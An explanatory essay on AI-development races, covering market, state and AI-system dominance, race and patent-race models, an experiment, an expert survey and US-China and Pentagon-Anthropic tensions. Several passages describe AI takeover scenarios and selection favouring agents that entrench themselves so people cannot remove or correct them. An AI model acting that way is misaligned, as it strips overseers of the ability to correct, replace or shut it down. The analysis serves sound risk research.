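# Competition in AI development and the risk that one system out-competes the rest

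## What it would mean for one AI system to out-compete the rest

Companies, and the governments that host and regulate them, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and put it to use. Leads in technology have usually shrunk, because followers copy, buy or hire what they lack. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a dispute over whether a lead in AI would shrink too. One camp expects rivals to catch up eventually, as they have with other technologies, while another thinks an AI leader might be able to entrench itself for good. If a leader can do that, the contest could end with one company, state or even AI system so far ahead that nobody else could resist it or catch it.

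### Who is competing in late 2026

A few American companies hold the frontier, the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places in the new version of the capability index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, and a Google model came sixth. Chinese developers follow. Their best-known models, such as Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the strongest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best publicly available model on 3 December, but cautioned that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

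The governments of the United States and China matter most. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of the world's computing power in AI clusters at about 75 per cent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. But the American government does not direct the country's companies. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though its Claude model was supporting American military operations at the time. In China, according to Segal, the Communist Party is clearly in control, though its interests sometimes differ from those of the firms.

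In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do every task people can do. A first-mover advantage is a benefit from being early, and it does not necessarily last.

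### Three kinds of dominance

Someone who warns that a competitor will "win" at AI may mean that one company will dominate the market, that one state or bloc will dominate the others, or that one AI system or family of systems will dominate both its rivals and people. Writers often treat these outcomes as the same, but any of them could happen without the other two.

A company could dominate the AI market without dominating anything else. Suppose one company sells nine-tenths of the world's AI services because its models are the best. It can charge what it likes, but it still pays taxes, answers to courts and runs its data centres on land that some government controls. The foreign states that buy from it keep their armies, and its models do what the company and its customers tell them to do. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, the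 AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it much more likely that others would confiscate such a firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with seizing the world's resources. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is a little more open to the possibility, and calls it plausible but unlikely that one company could out-produce everyone else. The company would need to acquire a monopoly on frontier AI and more than half of the world's physical capital without any government stepping in.

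Even if five companies in one country shared the market evenly and undercut one another until none of them made much money, the country itself could still dominate others. It would do so if its economy and armed forces gained so much more from AI than anyone else's that other states could no longer refuse what it asked. A group of allies could end up in the same position, and Forethought thinks the most likely version is a bloc led by the United States that keeps AI chips from authoritarian countries. Competition at home may make dominance abroad harder, because rival companies all want foreign customers, and foreigners can study and copy what they buy.

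In the remaining case, one family of AI systems displaces its competitors and leaves people with little say, without any company or country winning. For example, a free open-weight model could become the basis of most of the world's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Firms and ministries everywhere would run modified copies. The original developer would earn almost nothing from this, and no state would be ahead, since all of them would have the same model. But the copies would do most of the planning, negotiating and guarding of networks, and people could eventually find that they can't correct the copies or do without them.

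Having many AI systems that keep each other in check may not be enough to keep people safe. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives two reasons. The presence of many competing modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*, so a balance among AI systems need not protect anyone outside it. And if the systems are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all have the same flaw in their controls. A balance might still protect people, but the number of competing systems is a poor guide to whether it will.

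One kind of dominance can lead to another. Segal warns that laboratories that achieved superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in all fields, could use it to seize power. Forethought considers a small group that stages a coup and then runs the state through obedient AI. But each case requires a further step, and a company's large market share is by itself very weak evidence that a state, let alone an AI system, is about to dominate the world.

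### Decisive strategic advantage, singleton and decisive economic advantage

Most of this debate uses two terms that Bostrom supplied. One is "decisive strategic advantage". According to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by Forethought, an actor has this advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor may be a company, a state or an AI system, and it could have the advantage without ever using it. The definition also sets a very high bar. An AI system could destroy civilisation, and itself with it, without ever having had a decisive strategic advantage.

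In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

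An agency with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton by using its superior technology to stop others from catching up. States might also form one by agreeing to a common authority, even if none of them had been strong enough to impose it. Bostrom separates the question of whether a singleton forms from the question of whether a small group captures the future, since many people's wishes could shape what a singleton does.

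Under Bostrom's definition, a group of AI systems could also count as a singleton. If all sufficiently advanced agents came to hold fundamentally the same values or goals, Bostrom would treat them as one agency, even if none of them gave orders to the rest. Millions of copies of one model, running in different countries for different owners, could in principle meet that description, but only if their goals were similar enough, which a shared origin does not guarantee.

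The RAND term is more recent and narrower. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a competitive regime in which capability, deployment and investment feed back on one another. An early lead then reinforces itself, the gap in productivity and income keeps widening, and the follower cannot restore the balance in any strategically relevant period. This differs in kind from a first-mover advantage because it depends on the direction in which the gap is moving. A leader has a decisive economic advantage over a follower whose economy is nine-tenths as large if feedback widens the gap every year and no policy open to the follower would close it, but a leader with twice the follower's income does not have one if the follower is gaining ground. Economists call it convergence when such gaps shrink and divergence when they widen.

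Sytsma says that none of this amounts to coercive dominance. A leader with a decisive economic advantage may be unable to compel anyone by force, and may not want to. Whether its wealth leads to military or political dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice, and Sytsma takes no position on these in the RAND study. Forethought treats economic growth as a possible path to a decisive strategic advantage, one that a country could follow without aggression or breaking international norms. The two may differ largely because they consider leads of different sizes. A country twice as rich as its rival cannot ignore the rival's nuclear weapons, but Forethought considers a country that produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output, and it is much harder to say what would deter that country.

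### Two routes

There are two quite different ways in which competition might produce dominance. In one, a race produces a leader whose lead grows until rivals cannot respond. This is the runaway lead, and it needs all of the following:

1. Several competitors believe that it matters a great deal to be first, and so they race.
2. One of them gets ahead at the frontier.
3. Being ahead makes it advance faster. Its AI may speed up its own AI research, in the extreme case through an intelligence explosion, a period in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Or its income from AI may pay for hardware that followers cannot afford.
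4. The lead grows faster than diffusion wears it down. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others by trade, copying, hiring, publication or theft.
5. The leader turns its lead into power over the others before they, or its own government, intervene.
6. The leader keeps that power, and prevents anyone from catching up later.

These steps leave a company or a state in the lead. For an AI system to win, there must be one more step, after which the system, rather than the people who built it, decides how to use that lead.

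Companies and governments may race, and take all the risks of racing, because they expect the winner to gain a permanent advantage, even if no such advantage exists. The later steps depend on facts about the world, such as whether an early lead compounds or fades. RAND's simulations include many cases of each. Forethought regards diffusion as the most serious obstacle. It concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading, and it is unsure that any country would make that effort. Christiano's remark about confiscation concerns a different weak point, the period when a leader is already rich but not yet safe from those with armies.

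The other route does not depend on anybody pulling ahead. Many AI systems compete, and those best at surviving and spreading become the most common. The process is selection, and the fitness of a system is the rate at which people (or other systems) copy it or keep it, relative to the alternatives. Fitness in this sense implies nothing about merit. A rough example is a firm that has to choose between two AI agents for its accounts department. One points out when the firm could manage without it. The other works itself into so many procedures that removing it would be a nuisance. If firms keep renewing the contract for the entrenched agent, and developers build next year's agents on the designs that sold, agents that are hard to remove will become more common, though nobody asked for them and no agent had a plan. For selection to end in dominance, the following must hold:

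1. Many AI systems are in use, and they differ in ways that affect how widely people copy them and how long people keep them.
2. New systems inherit those differences, because developers copy old models, modify them, or train new models on their outputs, a practice called distillation.
3. The traits that help a system to spread include some that are bad for people.
4. Nobody can change what spreads, since any firm or state that holds back loses ground to one that does not.
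5. The systems that spread best come to hold so much of the world's work and resources that people cannot reverse the process.

For one family of systems to dominate, the population must also become more uniform over time, but it might well stay mixed.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that selection will favour AI systems that look after themselves. Bostrom makes an economic version of the argument, in which independent owners of digital workers would have strong incentives to keep making copies until the last copy earned only what it cost to run. If a country passed laws to protect the welfare of digital minds, the work would move abroad, and could do so quickly because software migrates more easily than people. Bostrom does not claim to know where this would lead, but argues that expecting a good outcome would require confidence that the fittest programs are also the ones with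 the most well-being or moral value, and that it is hard to see what could justify that confidence.

This argument relies on two doubtful claims, that AI systems will inherit bad traits and that the people choosing among them are helpless. Developers design AI systems deliberately, and buyers can prefer honest systems that are easy to switch off, in which case selection spreads those traits.

Evidence therefore bears on the two routes differently. A gap of about three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the public frontier, if it persists, counts against a runaway lead but not against selection, which requires close rivals. The remedies may also conflict. Bostrom points out that a singleton could end harmful selection by deliberately changing which traits succeed. But when one state in a divided world adopts a ruinous system, its competitors may overtake it, its people may leave, and better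 ideas may reach it from elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no competitors, and its people would have nowhere to go.

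## Why competitors race and take risks with safety

Careful development takes time because a developer has to test its AI and fix the problems it finds. A rival that skips some of this work may finish sooner. If finishing first matters enough, each competitor has a reason to skip a little, even though all of them would prefer that nobody did. It is harder to predict how much safety competitors will give up, or whether the leader or the followers will give up the most, and a mathematical model helps answer these questions.

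### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with s = 0.7 therefore exposes everyone to a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

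A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The enmity could come from commercial rivalry or from one government's fear of another.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up safety can raise a team's score by at most 1. When µ is 10, most gaps in capability are too large to close by cutting corners, but when µ is 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on how much safety each team gives up.

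Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. This may sound odd, but in 2013 people in AI research knew what resources they had and did not know how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

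- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This costs the team something only if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n. The expected loss is therefore ε/n.

At equilibrium, the gain from a small cut in safety, se/µ, equals the loss, 1/n, so s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, this formula gives 1 or more, and the teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Extra rivals do not change the gain, but they reduce the loss, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own carelessness.

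Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability, x. Weak teams expect to lose, so they take more risks than strong ones. In equilibrium a team chooses s = x/(en − e + 1) or 1, whichever is smaller, and the most capable team always wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up must be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, winning this way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will hold back as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n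 + 1)] when µ is below e. When µ is above e, the probability is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

These are the probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

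With two teams and full enmity, the race is perfectly safe when neither team knows any capabilities, because µ is just large enough for both to choose s = 1. If each team learns its own capability, the probability of disaster rises to 1/3. The winner's safety is half its capability, which averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3. If all capabilities are public, the probability of disaster is 5/12. The leader then chooses less than full safety whenever the runner-up's capability is within 1 of its own, even if both teams are very capable and would have been careful had they known less.

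Five teams are more dangerous than two in every column of the table. When all capabilities are public, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap between the leader and the runner-up from 2/3 to 1/3. Lower enmity reduces the danger because a team that minds a rival's success less has less to gain by winning instead.

As an exception to the rule about extra teams, more teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for instance, the probability of disaster is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. The rule about information also has an exception. Complete ignorance is always safest, but when skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know every team's capability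 than if each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of research in which carelessness brings little advantage. They are warier of secrecy, which might keep teams ignorant of one another's progress but also makes trust harder to build. Complete ignorance no longer seems possible anyway, since testing firms publicly rank the leading models. Merging has a drawback that is not included in their model, which is that combining everyone who might compete would create a single dominant developer.

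The model assumes that a race will produce a single winner, so it can't be used to judge whether a real race would. In the model, the first AI settles everything, and no team can do well by coming second or catch up a year later. The model shows how teams would behave if they believed this. It also assumes that every team chooses its level of safety once, without seeing what the others have chosen, and that safety work only slows a team down. Some safety work surely makes a product easier to sell, and to that extent the model exaggerates the pressure to cut safety work.

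### Why a follower might give up

Every team in this model stays in the race to the end, but when racing costs money, a follower may do better to quit. The economists Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied this problem in their 1983 paper *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* and found that even a tiny head start in a patent race can be enough to end the competition.

In the simplest case, two firms racing for a patent spend money on research at the same rate, and each firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment grows with its experience. The patent is valuable enough to support one firm's research, but if both kept going until one made the discovery, both would expect to lose money. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out at once, even though luck plays a part in discovery and the later firm's chance of winning would have been almost as good.

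The firm with the head start will be the first to gain enough experience that continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. From then on it will never quit, so the follower would have to. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the follower has no reason to spend anything.

The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog, meaning that it can overtake the leader in accumulated progress and become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this might happen. If research has stages, a follower who gets lucky in the early stage can jump ahead and perhaps drive the former leader out. Or if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader can react. In their example with a delay, firms can advance by one step or, at more than double the cost, by two. Two firms that are level near the end of the race both advance by two steps.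 A firm that is one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes advances by two, and a firm that is two steps behind always quits, after which the leader slows to one step. As the delay approaches zero, even the smallest lead again becomes decisive.

In other models, too, rivalry is fiercest when the race is close. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each has to go. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about the technology and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) reached similar results for a race with two stages, in which both firms speed up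 if the follower draws level. No firm that fell behind in the paper's simulations responded by spending more, though the paper does not rule this out.

A wide gap between competitors reduces the pressure to race. The leader in a patent race can slow to a cheaper pace, and the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be completely safe and still win if its rivals know how far ahead it is. But a competitor also needs a wide gap to leave the rest behind for good. Widening the leader's margin to reduce corner-cutting would therefore make a single winner more likely, while helping followers catch up might make everyone less careful.

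The two kinds of model seem to make conflicting predictions about followers. Followers in a patent race save their money, while weak teams in the AI model take risks with safety when they know they are weak. This is because a firm loses the money it spends on research whether or not it wins, but a team in the AI model suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. A developer without enough money to outspend the leader might still be tempted to take more risks than the leader does.

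AI developers have not quit as soon as they fell behind. The makers of the best open-weight models, for example, are still competing. This is consistent with patent-race models, in which followers quit only under conditions that AI may not meet. AI research has many stages with some luck in each, and companies keep their newest models private for a while, so a follower could overtake the leader. A follower can also earn money from models that are not the best, whereas the loser of a patent race may earn nothing. And AI development has no agreed finish line, unless some level of capability turns out to let its owner stop everyone else.

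### How people behave in a small race

People may not behave as either kind of model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this by pairing participants online and asking each to play a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Two players who both chose Safe got 1 unit of experimental money each, and two who both chose Unsafe got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

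However, a winner could lose everything. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In the 90 per cent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round would therefore have only a one in ten chance of keeping their earnings.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both versions. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Participants chose Unsafe 64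 per cent of the time in that version, a modest but statistically significant difference, so they did not ignore risk entirely.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns. In the clearest one, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly double when their rival had chosen it in the previous round. But the association is less than half as strong, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in the form of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

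The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern disappeared. If anything, players who were ahead were then more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of being ahead or behind is also hard to separate from habit, because the only way to get ahead in this game is to choose Unsafe more often than the other player.

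The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group who faced the same choices without a rival. Some people in such a group would probably have chosen Unsafe too, since it paid more in every round. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster hurts everyone. And people playing for a few pounds may not act as a company's board would with billions at stake. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another, which is reason enough to repeat it with a comparison group.

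### How dangerous experts think the race is

Nobody has measured how much safety AI developers have given up because of competition, or what harm will follow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the judgements of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

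One of the 24 risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush to develop and deploy AI to gain an advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

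If organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count as a catastrophe, so the estimate covers much more than human extinction.

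These are opinions, and they may overstate the risk, because people who study a danger for a living and volunteer for a survey about it may worry more than others do. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. When all the experts chose their three most concerning risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

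The experts estimated that practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations to reduce the risks would lower the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to about 7 per cent, one of the largest drops in the survey. One participant thought that developers could reduce the competitive pressure quite easily, for example by forming a mutual insurance company through which they would police one another. Another expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was likely, as car and chemical makers had done with their products.

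The survey treated the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI as a separate risk. Experts estimated its chance of causing a catastrophe at 18 per cent, falling only to 11 per cent with the same efforts. Part of the difference between the two risks could arise because different groups of experts rated them, and because the survey did not specify remedies, so the experts could have imagined different ones. But on these figures, the panel expected practical measures to reduce the risk from reckless racing more than the risk from one competitor gaining too much power.

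## How rivalry between companies and between states feed each other

Competition between AI companies for customers and competition between governments for security give people reasons to continue both. A company that dislikes a proposed limit can argue that it would help a foreign rival. A government that agrees will drop the limit and may also buy from the company, which helps the company improve its models. Officials abroad then have more to fear, so they press their own companies to keep up, which makes the first company's warning more convincing. Governments also depend on these companies for the most capable AI, so they have reasons to reward, direct and occasionally punish them.

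### The foreign rival as an argument

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, alongside President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American policy has followed similar reasoning. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that Trump began his second term by rescinding an order that required basic safety reports from AI companies. Six months later, the White House published an action plan, "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation.

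Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it with past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. But a company can also profit from a warning that is true. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and two other American agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

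Rivalry with China can also be an argument for oversight. In June 2026, after the White House moved to restrain the government's AI testing unit, the *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by Senator Budd's office, defended the unit. One reason it gave was that the unit shows the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

### Contracts, security demands and secrets

Segal notes that companies hold most of the knowledge about what frontier models can do, so a breakthrough or a hidden weakness may surprise officials. In early 2026 the American government tested how much pressure it could put on a supplier of these models.

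The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government typically reserves for adversaries, according to Transport Topics (2026). Anthropic replied that this set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government.

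OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI justified the deal partly on the grounds that potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to deliberately track or monitor Americans. The contract also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. As a further technical barrier, OpenAI keeps control of the models' safeguards and supplies the models only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and opposed the action against Anthropic.

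The government could break with one supplier because another was ready to sell. Competition among companies therefore gives a state more control over each of them and makes it harder for any one company to insist on limits that its rivals do not demand.

The break was never complete, however. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover, because the military was in the middle of major combat operations. The courts have disagreed about the government's power to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California called one such designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different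 rule, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and on 20 November Morse thought the full court would probably grant one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

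During the dispute, government specialists were testing Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity work. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours, though Tom's Hardware explains that this was an authorised test in which Mythos worked with other tools. In June the government restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models, even for Americans abroad. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* cites unofficial sources who said the company had refused a request to switch the model off temporarily. Within a few months, officials had judged Anthropic too unreliable to supply the Pentagon and its product too powerful for foreigners to use.

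The Washington Examiner reported that in October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies used the same term for the developers, announcing that "American SI companies" had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. SI stands for super intelligence, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

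The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement that announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had worked out with officials how much to reveal and when. Both companies now limit who can see the findings (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*) and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and officials coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

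The companies added that "American labs are not the only research labs". They were urging everyone to switch to safer encryption quickly, but the same point is an obvious reply to a request to stop looking for such weaknesses, since somebody else may find them first if American companies do not look.

### How China's government treats its developers

Segal writes that over the past decade China has pursued a policy of military-civil fusion, which helps its armed forces get technologies with both civilian and military uses faster. The Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it. Segal considers the stability of this relationship a competitive advantage, and the American government's year of dealings with Anthropic helps show why. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that Beijing uses every tool of state power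 to give Chinese companies an advantage, and that these companies sell abroad while their home market stays protected.

Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public statements or actions that it is racing to build superintelligence, though they cite an October 2025 news report that people there were starting to talk about it. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Heavy government support for AI companies does not prove that such a race exists, because the government may want better factories and more exports. China's best-known developers also publish their trained models, which is some evidence that they aren't seeking a monopoly. However, they could keep later models private, and a secret state project would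 leave little public trace.

If China is not racing now, American policy could change that. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how this might happen. When leaders start to worry about how their AI compares with a rival's, they put more chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers into AI. They may also try to damage the rival's supply of these resources, and the paper cites Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example. The rival can then respond in the same ways. The model is a diagram of causes that Clancy and Naugle consider plausible, without numbers, so it shows how an arms race could sustain itself but not how likely one is.

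### The argument that a state must lead or be dominated

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes his claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". It might, for instance, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence so effective that the enemy could no longer threaten to retaliate. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. On this view, democracies cannot stay safe by declining to compete, because someone else will build superintelligence and democracies will then have no defence against it.

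Aschenbrenner thought racing could even help with safety. A country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI controllable, and could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since a leader who is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. But followers in that model can only try to win the race, so it leaves out the possibility that they bomb the leader's data centres.

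Amodei made a similar argument in a September 2026 essay that also called for slower development at the frontier. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that if China led in AI, the whole world, not only the United States, would be in grave danger. He argued that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies were avoiding, and that if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

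*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that the essay it criticizes leaves out most of the steps between a better model and military domination. A country can lead in cyberattacks, robotics or scientific discovery without leading in the others, and its lead may last only until the next model comes out. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews. These gaps do not refute the argument, since sufficiently capable AI might help to fill them. The case for racing therefore depends on how quickly a country could turn AI into industrial and military strength.

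### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman do not dispute that superintelligence could be decisive. They ask what else must be true if it is. The first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage only if its capability rose very suddenly and if it could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. With gradual progress, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or step in before it was too late. They argue that a technology with these properties would bring three dangers:

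- **War.** A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres. It might hold back if it did not understand the danger, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might not know about the project, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Theft creates a further problem for the leader. If rivals can steal its work, it loses its lead, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.
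- **Loss of control.** A sudden jump in capability leaves very little time to develop new methods of control, and a system that could defeat every army could also defeat its owners.
- **Tyranny at home.** The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. They could stage a coup, for example.

Rendall and colleagues also name the first two dangers, and add that whoever starts a race might lose it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

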